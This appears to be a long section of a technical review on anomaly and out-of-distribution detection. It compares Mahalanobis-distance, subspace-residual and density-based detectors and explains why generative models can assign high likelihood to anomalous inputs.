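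## Which part of the model does the detecting, and is one subspace enough?

The class-conditional Gaussian score adds up squared deviations from the nearest class mean along hundreds of directions. A high AUROC doesn't show which of these directions the detector needs, or whether it needs the class means. Researchers have tested this by removing parts of the score and measuring detection again.

### Directions with little variance

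The detector of Lee and colleagues worked very well even though it assumes, implausibly, that all classes share one covariance matrix. To find out why, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, plotted the features of an MNIST classifier with only two units in its last feature layer. The classes spread from the centre in different directions, so a shared covariance matrix described them badly. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that the detector relies on something that appears only in high dimensions.

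Kamoi and Kobayashi's main test used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 units in the last feature layer and house numbers from SVHN as anomalies. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term, z_j² / λ_j, for each eigenvector of the shared covariance matrix. Summing over any subset of the eigenvectors gives what they call a partial Mahalanobis distance. They split the eigenvectors after the ninth, an arbitrary choice. The first nine account for about 70% of the variance.

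| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest class mean, all 512 directions | 93.9% |
| The same, directions 1 to 9 only | 88.1% |
| The same, directions 10 to 512 only | 94.1% |
| Distance to the overall mean, ignoring classes, all 512 directions | 93.9% |
| The same, directions 10 to 512 only | 93.9% |
| Euclidean distance to the mean | 89.3% |

Leaving out the nine highest-variance directions did not make detection worse, partly because each direction adds only about 1 to the score of a normal input, so these nine supply less than 2% of it. The nine also reached 88.1% by themselves, which is high for so few directions. The experiment therefore shows that the low-variance directions are enough to detect house numbers, but not that each of them is more useful than a high-variance one.

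For classification, the result was the opposite. A simple classifier that used only the nine strongest directions of the whole training set was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of what the detector measures therefore helps little in telling classes apart. Lee and colleagues derived their score from a model of classification, but that derivation doesn't explain why the score detects anomalies.

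### Class means

The table also shows that the detector does not need to model each class separately. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted one Gaussian to all the training features, with a single mean and covariance matrix, and called the resulting score the marginal Mahalanobis distance. It had the same AUROC as the original score.

This is less surprising because the overall and within-class covariances differ only by the covariance of the class means, which spans at most nine dimensions for ten classes. The two scores can therefore differ only in how they treat nine linear combinations of the 512 features.

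The full detector, which changes the inputs and uses several layers, gave similar results. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested it with and without class means on 18 combinations of network, normal data and anomalies. When they tuned both versions on the same kind of anomaly as in the test, the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.8 points.

When tuned on one kind of anomaly and tested on another, the versions with and without class means sometimes differed widely, but neither was consistently better. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuned on LSUN scenes and tested on SVHN, the AUROC was 97.9% with class means and 78.8% without. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, it was 43.4% with class means and 76.7% without. These large swings in both directions probably reflect unstable layer weights more than the value of class means. Class means also helped detect one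 adversarial attack, DeepFool. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 85.3% to 73.5% without them.

These findings seem to contradict those of Ren and colleagues, who found the useful differences in the 120 strongest directions and improved detection by subtracting the marginal distance from the original distance. The results probably differ because the anomalies were different. House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and their features deviate in almost every direction, including hundreds in which normal features barely vary. The CIFAR-10 images that Ren and colleagues tested on a CIFAR-100 network were much closer to the normal data. The part of the score that detects anomalies therefore depends on the kind of anomaly.

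If the Mahalanobis distance and the classifier's confidence rely on different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added the ODIN score, which measures confidence, to the marginal distance. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuned on SVHN and tested on TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 68.2% for ODIN, 74.1% for the marginal distance and 86.3% for the combination. But for the ResNet in the same test, ODIN alone scored only 57.0%, and adding it lowered the marginal distance's AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%.

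### The residual alone

A further simplification keeps only the residual. In *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) project a feature vector onto a PCA subspace, map the result back to the full feature space, and take the distance between the original and the reconstruction, which they call the feature reconstruction error. With ordinary PCA, this error equals the residual length r_k. It omits the in-subspace term, the logarithmic terms and the division by b_k.

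They fitted a separate subspace to each class and tested three layers of three networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN respectively. They tested each network on two sets of anomalies, and the table gives the mean AUROC over the six tests.

| Score | Nearest the output | Next | Furthest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance with tied covariance | 91.2% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Class densities of Ahuja and colleagues | 94.1% | 92.3% | 95.5% |
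| Residual after ordinary PCA | 93.4% | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Residual after kernel PCA | 91.3% | 93.9% | 96.1% |

In the layer nearest the output, the residual did almost as well as the class densities and better than the tied model. Ahuja and colleagues fitted the densities to features they had first reduced with PCA, which discards roughly the directions that the residual measures. Two scores that use largely different parts of the feature space therefore performed about equally well, which suggests that the evidence for these anomalies is spread over many directions.

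The linear residual was much less reliable in the inner layers. On the CIFAR-10 network's middle layer, its AUROC for SVHN was 48.5%, slightly worse than chance. The pooled features nearly fill that layer's feature space, so if the class subspaces are almost as large, few directions remain in which an anomaly could produce a residual. Kernel PCA raised the AUROC in that test to 92.4%. This fits the idea that networks flatten their classes only near the output, although the linear residual matched or beat the kernel version in some inner-layer tests.

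The residual's main advantage is that it takes little computation, only a few projections. It also needs little data. When Ndiour and colleagues used a fifth of the training set, AUROC fell by less than one point in most tests.

### Adding the classifier's evidence

A residual from a subspace shared by all classes does not indicate which class an input resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) developed virtual-logit matching (*ViM*) for classifiers with many classes. The method adds class information from the classifier's own scores.

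The method starts by shifting the origin of the feature space so that the class scores s_i no longer need constant terms. It then finds the D directions from that origin along which the training features are largest, and computes the length r of the part of a new feature vector outside them. Multiplied by a constant α, this length becomes the score of an imaginary extra class, "none of the above". The detector's output is the softmax probability of that class:

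ViM(x) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_i exp(s_i))

The constant α is the average of the largest class score over the training images, divided by their average residual. It puts the two quantities on the same scale, so either a large residual or a low class score is enough to raise the output. Suppose the largest class score averages 10, the residual averages 4, and the other class scores are too small to matter. Then α is 2.5, and an average training image gets a probability of 50%. An anomaly with a largest class score of 10 but a residual of 8 gets more than 99.99%. An anomaly with an average residual but a largest class score of 6 gets about 98%.

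Taking the log odds of this probability doesn't change the ranking of inputs, and gives

αr − log Σ_i exp(s_i)

The sum of exponentials is a known measure of a classifier's confidence, and its logarithm is called the energy score. ViM is therefore the residual minus the energy score, with both on a common scale.

Wang and colleagues tested it on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet, and on a vision transformer first trained on a broader dataset. The anomalies were photographs of textures, plant photographs from iNaturalist, images known to fool detectors (ImageNet-O), and 17,632 varied images that people had checked one by one (OpenImage-O). The table gives the AUROC.

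| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | Mean, BiT | Mean, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% | 84.8% | 78.5% | 94.9% |
| Residual | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 92.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 86.6% | 96.0% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 96.2% |

On BiT, the residual was far better than energy on textures but worse on iNaturalist, and combining the two beat either alone on every dataset. The residual was least useful on iNaturalist partly because the residuals there were the shortest of the four datasets, averaging 4.7 compared with 8.2 for textures. A score based on class probabilities alone reached 93.0% on iNaturalist, ahead of ViM. On the transformer, ViM's lead over the Mahalanobis distance shrank to 0.2 points.

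ViM uses a single subspace for all thousand ImageNet classes, with 1,000 dimensions for BiT and 512 for the transformer. Its results support the claim that features are low-dimensional. ViM doesn't test whether each class has its own subspace, because all its class information comes from the classifier.

WDiscOOD (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also combines evidence about classes with evidence that ignores them, but it takes both from the features. It uses linear discriminant analysis to find directions that separate the class means well relative to the variation within classes. It measures the distance to the nearest class centre in those directions and the distance to the centre of all the training data in the remaining directions. Its score is a weighted sum of the two distances.

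In *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026), "residual" has another meaning. The method takes the classifier's weight vector w for the predicted class and splits the feature vector z into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it:

z_⊥ = z − (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

This removes only one direction. For a 512-dimensional feature vector, the other 511 directions still contain most of the variation within the class. The residual of a class subspace excludes that variation, so the two quantities are very different even though they share a name.

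CORE also ignores the length of z_⊥ and uses only its direction. From a few training images per class, it computes the average direction of z_⊥ for each class. For a new input, it computes the cosine of the angle between the input's z_⊥ and the average for the predicted class. If the classifier confidently mistakes an anomaly for a dog, the anomaly's features may have a large component along the dog weights, but its z_⊥ may point in a different direction from the dog average. CORE puts this cosine and the energy score on the same scale and adds them.

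Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other scores on two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and three trained on ImageNet, with eight sets of anomalies for each. CORE's mean AUROC was 84.9%, and it ranked first on three of the five networks. The normalised Mahalanobis distance averaged 83.6%, energy 80.6% and the plain Mahalanobis distance 74.5%. The lead over the normalised distance is small, but CORE needs only about 13 images per ImageNet class and no covariance matrix.

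They argue that the two parts of the score fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature vector. But perpendicular parts can still be statistically related, and they measured a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40. Energy also depends on the weight vectors of all the other classes, which generally have components in the space of z_⊥. The results are better evidence for combining the two scores than the geometric argument.

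### How a pooled subspace accepts too much

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using many subspaces instead of one. The clearest test of that effect comes from industrial inspection, where a detector has to find defects after seeing only one to four photographs of a flawless product.

*SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) uses a single subspace. It runs each photograph through DINOv2, a network trained without labels, which produces a vector of 1,536 numbers for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. It also rotates each photograph 30 times to get more data. It fits one PCA to all the patch vectors, keeps enough directions for 99% of the variance, and scores each patch of a new photograph by its squared residual. The photograph's score is the average of its highest 1% of patch scores, because a defect usually covers a small area.

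Lendering and colleagues justify the residual with probabilistic PCA, where the residual is the part of the log likelihood that depends on directions outside the subspace. With one photograph per category, they report an AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec AD, a standard collection of products and materials with defects, and 93.2% on VisA, a similar collection with more complex objects.

A photograph of a circuit board contains several kinds of patch, such as bare board, solder and chips, and each may vary in its own way. The law of total covariance shows what happens when one PCA has to cover them all. If group k has a share π_k of the patches, mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, and μ is the overall mean, the covariance of the pooled data is

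Σ = Σ_k π_k Σ_k + Σ_k π_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

where the symbol Σ_k in front of π_k is a sum over the groups. The first part is the average variation within groups, and the second is the variation between their means. Along any single direction v, every group adds a variance that is zero or positive, so nothing cancels. A direction in which even one group varies strongly will have substantial variance in the pooled data.

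For example, suppose solder makes up a tenth of the patches and has variance 4 along v, while all other patches have variance 0.01 there. If the group means don't differ along v, the pooled variance is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.409, about 40 times the noise level, so PCA will probably include v in the subspace. If a patch of bare board deviates by 1 along v, which is ten standard deviations for its group, that group's density would add 100 to the score. With v inside the subspace, the pooled residual adds nothing. Even a pooled Gaussian with an in-subspace term would add only 1 / 0.409, or about 2.4.

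Leaving v out of the subspace would also fail, because ordinary solder would then cause false alarms. Pröll and Hegenbart (2026) make this argument in *One Subspace Is Not Enough* for giving each group its own subspace.

### Replacing one subspace with 128

LocalSubspaceAD groups the patches of the flawless photographs with k-means, a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of K centres and updating the centres, until they stop changing. It fits a PCA to each group, again keeping 99% of the variance, and scores a new patch by its squared residual from the nearest subspace. The standard setting is K = 128. With K = 1 and the same features, the method is the same as SubspaceAD.

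The pooled subspace needed about 940 of the 1,536 directions, and the median local subspace needed 312. Differences between the 128 group means can account for at most 127 dimensions of this gap. The rest would have to come from groups that vary in different directions.

But the local subspaces are also small because the groups are small. On VisA with one photograph, the median group had about 420 patches and kept 184 directions. With four photographs, it had about 1,680 patches and kept 437 directions, while the pooled subspace grew only from 952 to 1,004. The figure of 312 therefore partly reflects limited data, and even a random set of 420 patches would give a subspace of fewer than 420 dimensions. Detection results are needed to show whether the grouping matters.

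Pröll and Hegenbart repeated each comparison with ten random choices of the flawless photographs. With DINOv2 features, 128 subspaces raised the image-level AUROC over SubspaceAD by 1.2 points on MVTec AD, 1.4 on VisA and 1.8 on a third collection, Real-IAD, averaged over tests with one, two and four photographs. The advantage held for all ten choices. With DINOv3, a newer network, the gain on VisA was 3.0 points.

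They also measured how well the methods locate defects. One measure, AUPR, is the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows the share of flagged pixels that are really defective at each share of defective pixels found. The other, AUPRO, measures how much of each defective region the detector covers at low false-alarm rates. The gains on VisA depended strongly on the kind of object:

| Objects in VisA | AUROC, one subspace | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPR | Change in AUPRO |
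|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several items in one photograph | 91.7% | +2.0 | +8.4 | +0.5 |
| Circuit boards | 92.0% | +2.8 | +5.9 | +0.8 |
| One item | 97.6% | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The covariance argument predicts this pattern, because a uniform object has few groups with conflicting directions. But the results behind the averages varied among the four categories with a single item. AUROC fell by 2.6 points on cashews and 1.1 on fryums (a fried snack), but rose by about half a point each on chewing gum and pipe-shaped fryums. The single subspace was also already close to perfect on these categories, which left little room for improvement.

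More subspaces didn't always help. In a test on VisA with three random choices of photographs, the AUROC was 94.1% with one subspace, fell to 91.8% with two, and didn't exceed 94.1% until there were 16. It peaked at 95.6% with 64 subspaces and was 95.2% with 1,024.

The initial drop comes partly from comparing subspaces of different dimensions. A subspace with more directions leaves a smaller residual for almost any patch, including a defective one, and the detector takes the smallest residual. When Pröll and Hegenbart gave all subspaces the same dimension, the loss at K = 2 shrank from 2.3 points to 1.0. But the gain at K = 64 disappeared, so that gain depended on giving simpler groups smaller subspaces.

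### What produces the gain

Using 128 subspaces gives each group its own mean and directions, and adds parameters to the model. Pröll and Hegenbart separated these effects on VisA. The table gives the change from SubspaceAD, in points, with four flawless photographs.

| Variant | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRO |
|---|---|---|
| Own mean and own subspace per group | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Own mean, one shared subspace | 0.0 | +0.1 |
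| One shared mean, own subspace | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| Random groups of equal size | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Random groups with the sizes of the k-means groups | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Distance to the nearest of 256 centres, no subspaces | −1.1 | −3.6 |

Detection depends on the directions, not the means. A shared mean with separate subspaces did as well as the full method, while separate means with a shared subspace gave almost no improvement. Kamoi and Kobayashi likewise found that class means added little to the Mahalanobis distance, although they never tested separate directions. The last row shows that the method does more than memorize typical patches.

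Random groups of equal size achieved more than half of the gain in AUROC, even though they have no relation to what the patches show. With one photograph, they raised AUROC by 0.8 points but did not improve AUPRO. Much of the improvement in deciding whether a product is defective may therefore come from having many small subspaces, whatever they represent. Coherent groups contributed the rest, and they mattered more for locating the defect when data were scarce.

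A poor grouping can even make detection worse. When Pröll and Hegenbart picked 128 centres at random, kept them fixed and assigned every patch to the nearest one, the AUROC was about 1.4 points lower than with a single subspace. Such groups still contain similar patches, but their sizes are probably very uneven, and the large groups would then have large subspaces that reconstruct almost anything. Reassigning each patch to the subspace with the smallest residual and refitting didn't recover the lost AUROC, and it took 45 minutes instead of about one.

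### Adding the rest of the density

LocalSubspaceAD scores patches by distance alone, so it omits most of the terms in the density derived earlier for class subspaces. In their supplement, Pröll and Hegenbart restored the missing terms one at a time, which tests the formula unusually directly. They kept the groups and subspaces but replaced the separate b_k with one noise variance σ² for all groups, estimated from the pooled residuals. With a shared σ², the residual term ranks patches exactly as distance does, so any change in performance comes from the other terms.

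With 128 components, adding the in-subspace term and then the logarithmic terms changed each of the three measures by at most about 0.1 points on all three collections. The complete density was 0.1 points better in AUPRO on MVTec AD and up to 0.1 points worse in AUROC. Summing the densities of all components instead of taking the best one made no difference, as expected in 1,536 dimensions.

With fewer components, the extra terms more often made detection worse. They lowered the AUROC by 0.2 to 0.6 points with 4 to 32 components, and the AUPR by 1.1 points with a single subspace. The full density recovered only 0.15 of the 2.3 points lost at K = 2, even though its logarithmic terms should penalise the components with large subspaces that seemed to cause that drop.

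The in-subspace term was important in Tipping and Bishop's hemisphere example because the planes passed close to distant points. This happens less in high dimensions. A deviation in a random direction has about 80% of its squared length outside a 312-dimensional subspace of a 1,536-dimensional space, so an unrelated patch will usually have a large residual anyway. The in-subspace term would still catch a defect that exaggerates a normal kind of variation, but such defects seem to be rare in these collections.

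Fitting the mixture by maximum likelihood made detection worse, even though it raises the density of the training patches. Pröll and Hegenbart started expectation-maximisation from the k-means groups and scored patches with the resulting density. AUROC on VisA fell by 2.5 points with one photograph and by 1.3 with four.

### Why separate noise variances made detection collapse

Giving each component its own noise variance, as the standard mixture of probabilistic PCAs does, had the largest effect in the supplement. With one photograph per VisA category and DINOv2 features, the full density with separate variances scored 26.6 points lower in AUPRO than LocalSubspaceAD. Dividing each residual by its component's variance, without the other terms, lowered AUPRO by 53.9 points. With DINOv3 features, the same division lowered it by 81 points, from 94.7.

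Pröll and Hegenbart say they pool the variance because an estimate from few patches is unreliable. Taking the minimum over components makes such errors much more damaging. Suppose one component out of 128 has a noise variance estimate that is 100 times too large. Its residual term is then 100 times too small for every patch, so that component will often have the lowest score even for patches that belong to other components. Defects anywhere in the photograph can then be mistaken for noisy members of that component.

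Small groups can easily produce an error of this size. A group of 20 patches has at most 19 eigenvalues above zero, and may need 18 of them to reach 99% of its variance. The pooled formula averages the leftover 1% over the discarded directions that have any sample variance, which in this case is a single direction. A group of 1,000 patches that keeps 300 directions spreads its leftover 1% over 699. If both groups have the same total variance, the small group's noise variance is almost 700 times as large. Averaging instead over all the discarded directions, including those with no sample variance, makes the variances of small groups far too low, so ordinary new patches look abnormal under those groups' models.

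Two other results fit this account. The logarithmic terms penalize components with a large noise variance, and the full density, which includes these terms, lost half as much as the scaled residual. Using four photographs, which gives four times as many patches per group, reduced the loss in AUPRO with DINOv2 to 2.9 points for the full density and 4.8 for the scaled residual.

Pooling solves the problem because the large groups then determine the variance for every group. It mattered more here than in Bouveyron and colleagues' simulations because a typical group had only 420 points in 1,536 dimensions, and the smallest had far fewer.

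### From image patches to labelled classes

The collapse is probably less severe for a classifier with plenty of data. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, and the last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, so the leftover variance of each class is much easier to estimate. ImageNet lies in between, with about 1,300 images per class and often 1,000 to 2,000 units. The patches in the inspection experiments also overlap more in content than their number suggests, because they come from 31 versions of each photograph. Even with plenty of data, a class that really is much noisier than the rest can accept anomalies that lie near a quieter class.

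It is less clear whether the benefit of many subspaces carries over to labelled classes. K-means groups patches whose features are close together, but a label may cover several clusters. In the inspection tests, an unsuitable grouping did worse than none, and two to eight k-means groups also did worse than one. Ten labelled classes might or might not be a suitable grouping.

The features also differ, because DINOv2 learned without labels, whereas training a classifier shrinks the variation within each class near the output. This may leave less difference in direction for separate subspaces to capture. Consistent with this, Ahuja and colleagues found that separate class covariances helped much less near the output than in earlier layers.

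## Why can an anomalous input receive a high likelihood?

The density-based detectors described so far flag an input when its density is too low. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly by the same rule, as a point where the density of normal data is at or below some threshold. The rule can fail even if the fitted density is exactly right. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region of very high density contains almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

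### Density and typicality

A Gaussian in 100 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction has its highest density at the mean. At a distance of 10 from the mean, the density is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Yet nearly all samples lie at about that distance. Their squared distance averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14, and only about seven samples in a million have a squared distance below 50.

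The samples concentrate in a thin shell because there is so little volume near the center. Moving from distance 10 to distance 5 raises the density by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶, but a ball of radius 5 has 10³⁰ times less volume than a ball of radius 10.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose testing whether an input belongs to such a shell. The entropy H of a density f is the average of −log f(x) over samples from f, and a point is typical if its own −log f(x) is within a small distance ε of H. For a Gaussian in p dimensions, this condition becomes

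½ |M² − p| ≤ ε

where M is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. They illustrate it with a Gaussian over images whose mean is a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density of all, but samples never look like it. *SCOPED* (2025) goes further and defines out-of-distribution points as those that are not typical, whether their density is too low or too high.

The detector for the example class in earlier sections flags only inputs with M² above 124. An input exactly at the class mean has M² = 0, which is seven standard deviations below the class's average M², yet the detector scores it as the most normal input possible.

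### Classes of unequal dimension

Suppose two classes have p = 100, a noise variance of 0.01 and in-subspace variances of 1, but one has a 5-dimensional subspace and the other a 50-dimensional one. The peak density of a Gaussian is proportional to det(Σ_k)^(−1/2). This factor is 10⁹⁵ for the 5-dimensional class and 10⁵⁰ for the 50-dimensional class, so the 5-dimensional class has a peak density 10⁴⁵ times as high. Its density is higher because its probability is concentrated in a much smaller volume.

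This factor corresponds to a difference of 207 in −2 log f. Without the constant p log 2π, −2 log f averages about −338 for members of the 5-dimensional class and about −130 for members of the 50-dimensional class, with a standard deviation of 14 in each.

If the classes are equally common and far apart, a single likelihood threshold that accepts 95% of all normal inputs rejects 10% of the 50-dimensional class and practically none of the 5-dimensional class. This threshold accepts inputs with M² up to about 118 in the 50-dimensional class and about 326 in the 5-dimensional one. Moving a member of the 5-dimensional class by 1 in a random direction raises its M² from about 100 to about 195. The common threshold therefore accepts practically all such anomalies, although a limit of 124 on M² would reject nearly all of them.

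The noisy class in the earlier example hid anomalies because its noise variance was larger. In this example the noise variances are equal, and the difference in dimension alone is enough to hide anomalies. The tied-covariance model avoids this problem because its logarithmic terms are the same for every class.

### Noise close to zero

The gap between the two classes is 45 log(1/b), so it doubles to 414 when b falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and grows without limit as b approaches zero. In that limit, the ranking of normal inputs by likelihood depends almost entirely on the dimension of their class.

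This harms detection less than one might expect, because the residual term r²/b grows much faster than the logarithm as b shrinks. At b = 0.0001, a squared residual of 1 adds 10,000 to the score. A model with very little noise will still flag points clearly outside every subspace if b is accurate, but it can't fairly compare points very close to different subspaces.

Fitting can also go wrong when the data have almost no noise. Brown and colleagues cite work by Dai and Wipf (2019) and by Loaiza-Ganem and others (2022) on manifold overfitting, where a density fitted to low-dimensional data by maximum likelihood does not recover their distribution, even from unlimited data. The Gaussian formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose the data lie exactly in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space. Reducing b, the variance in each of the other 90 directions, tenfold raises the log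 density of every training point by about 104. Overestimating all ten variances inside the subspace by a factor of 4 lowers the average log density by only about 3. A model can therefore reach an extremely high likelihood while describing the variation inside the subspace badly.

Fitting one Gaussian per labelled class largely avoids this error, because the maximum-likelihood estimates of the in-subspace variances don't depend on b. Mixtures fitted by expectation-maximisation are more prone to it, because a component can shrink onto a few points.

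### The choice of coordinates

Density values also depend on the scale used to measure the data. Suppose the logarithm of an image's brightness has a standard Gaussian distribution. On the logarithmic scale, brightness levels of 0.37 and 2.72 are one standard deviation below and above the mean, so they have equal density. On the original scale, the same distribution has a density 7.4 times as high at 0.37 as at 2.72, because equal steps in the logarithm are smaller steps in brightness near 0.37.

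Over 100 independent measurements, this factor could grow to about 10⁸⁷. A linear change of coordinates keeps the inputs in the same order of density because it multiplies every density by the same constant, but a nonlinear change, such as taking logarithms, can reorder them. Whether an image has a low density therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood can fail badly on real images. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10. A flow is an invertible network that turns each image into a vector of the same length, and training makes these vectors resemble Gaussian noise. The density of an image is the Gaussian density of its vector multiplied by how much the network stretches volume around that image.

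Likelihood is measured here in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of coordinates, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 coordinates, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of SVHN, even though the model was not trained on SVHN images.

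The same happened when Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. A model trained on SVHN doesn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images, so the effect runs in one direction only. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the results.

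"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" approximates the log density with a quadratic function around the mean to explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets have similar means, but SVHN varies less. Summed over all pixels, the variance of each colour channel is 50 to 54 for SVHN and 59 to 68 for CIFAR-10. SVHN therefore "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, closer to the centre, where the approximate density is higher. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood, which supports this explanation.

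The explanation is exact for a single Gaussian because its log density is quadratic. If foreign inputs have the same mean as the normal data but half the variance in every direction, their M² averages p/2 instead of p. A one-sided detector will therefore score them, on average, as more normal than the training data.

### Entropy, dimension or a bad fit?

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used to analyse the paradox. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q that of foreign data and f the fitted density. Then

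E_P[log f] − E_Q[log f] = KL(Q‖f) − KL(P‖f) + H(Q) − H(P)

where E is an average and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly f describes a distribution. If f fits the normal data perfectly, KL(P‖f) is zero. Foreign data then get the higher average likelihood whenever their entropy is lower by more than KL(Q‖f). In the half-variance example with p = 100, the entropy is lower by 34.7 and the divergence is only 9.7, so foreign inputs have an average log density 25 higher.

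Kim and Yoon tested this by adding random noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. Without noise, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave most of them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. With a noise standard deviation above about 0.01, the AUROC came close to 100%. A practical detector can't add noise only to anomalies, so theirs adds more noise to images whose features, computed by a separate network, are less similar to those of the training data. The detector worked about as well when they replaced each image entirely with noise of the chosen strength. This strongly suggests that the similarity measure detects the anomalies and that the flow mostly measures how much noise the method added.

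*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains the paradox in terms of local dimension. Its simplest example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The component for normal data is a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other component is a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it holds a tiny share δ of the probability. The needle's peak density is higher than the disc's whenever ε is below about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, it is ten times as high, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

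A model can therefore give foreign images a high density and still almost never generate one, if those images lie near a set of lower dimension than the normal data. The effect does not occur when the foreign data have a higher dimension, because a high density around them would then fill a larger volume, and the model would generate such images.

The example does not explain why a model would place a needle exactly where an unseen dataset lies. Kamkari and colleagues refer to earlier findings that flows concentrate on local correlations between pixels, which many image datasets share. They also discuss two rival explanations. Zhang and others attribute the high likelihoods to a poor fit, while Le Lan and Dinh attribute them to the dependence of density on coordinates. Kamkari and colleagues object to the first explanation because the models also gave images from unseen datasets higher likelihoods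 than images the models had generated themselves, which a mismatch with the training data would not explain. These accounts overlap considerably, since a distribution concentrated near a lower-dimensional set will often have lower entropy too.

### What carries over to Gaussian mixtures on features

The shell explanation applies to any high-dimensional Gaussian, and unequal dimensions matter whenever each class has its own covariance. A model with one component per labelled class is unlikely to contain a needle that holds almost no probability, because every component describes real training data. The explanation based on neighbouring pixels doesn't apply directly to a feature vector, whose coordinates are not pixels.

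Complete reversals also seem to be rare in feature spaces. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tables of ordinary measurements and on ten sets of image or text features. Its AUROC was below 50% on only one table, at 46.5%. On nine of the ten feature sets, the flow beat all six neural-network detectors it was compared with. Its AUROC was 95.3% for features of CIFAR-10 images, but only 58.4% for SVHN and 50.1% for film reviews, where the other detectors also did poorly.

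These results come from flows rather than Gaussian mixtures. But the flow used, NICE, scales volume by the same factor around every input, so it ranks inputs only by the density of the noise vectors it maps them to. If the noise is Gaussian, this means ranking them by distance from the centre, much like using a Mahalanobis distance after a nonlinear change of coordinates.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from raw images to lower dimension and weaker correlations. To test the effect of dimension, they reduced images to fewer, roughly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 99.3% to 86.2%. Reducing the dimension therefore weakened the effect but did not remove it, and a layer with 512 or more units is not low-dimensional by this standard.

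### Testing for typicality

A two-sided test rejects inputs whose density is too high as well as too low. For a Gaussian with p = 100, a test that accepts M² between about 74 and 130 accepts 95% of normal inputs. It catches inputs near the mean, but its upper limit is slightly higher than the one-sided test's limit of 124.

Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 test flags a batch of inputs if its average −log f(x) differs from the training average by more than a threshold set on held-out data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two SVHN images and 100% of batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of normal batches. Averaging over a batch reduces random variation, so these results overstate how well the test works on a single image. When the anomalies came from CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. For a model trained on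 CelebA, the CIFAR images had almost the same likelihoods as the faces, so no threshold on likelihood could separate them.

Treating unusually high densities as a sign of anomaly can also reduce performance when anomalous inputs don't receive higher densities than normal ones. On Kim and colleagues' tables, the plain likelihood outperformed the typicality test on every overall measure.

Applying the test to a whole mixture can make detection worse. In the example with unequal dimensions, the two classes have average scores of −338 and −130, so the overall average is −234, a score that practically no normal input has. Moving a member of the 5-dimensional class by 1 in a random direction gives it a score of about −243. The test would therefore rate this anomaly as more typical than nearly all the normal data. A mixture needs a separate test for each class.

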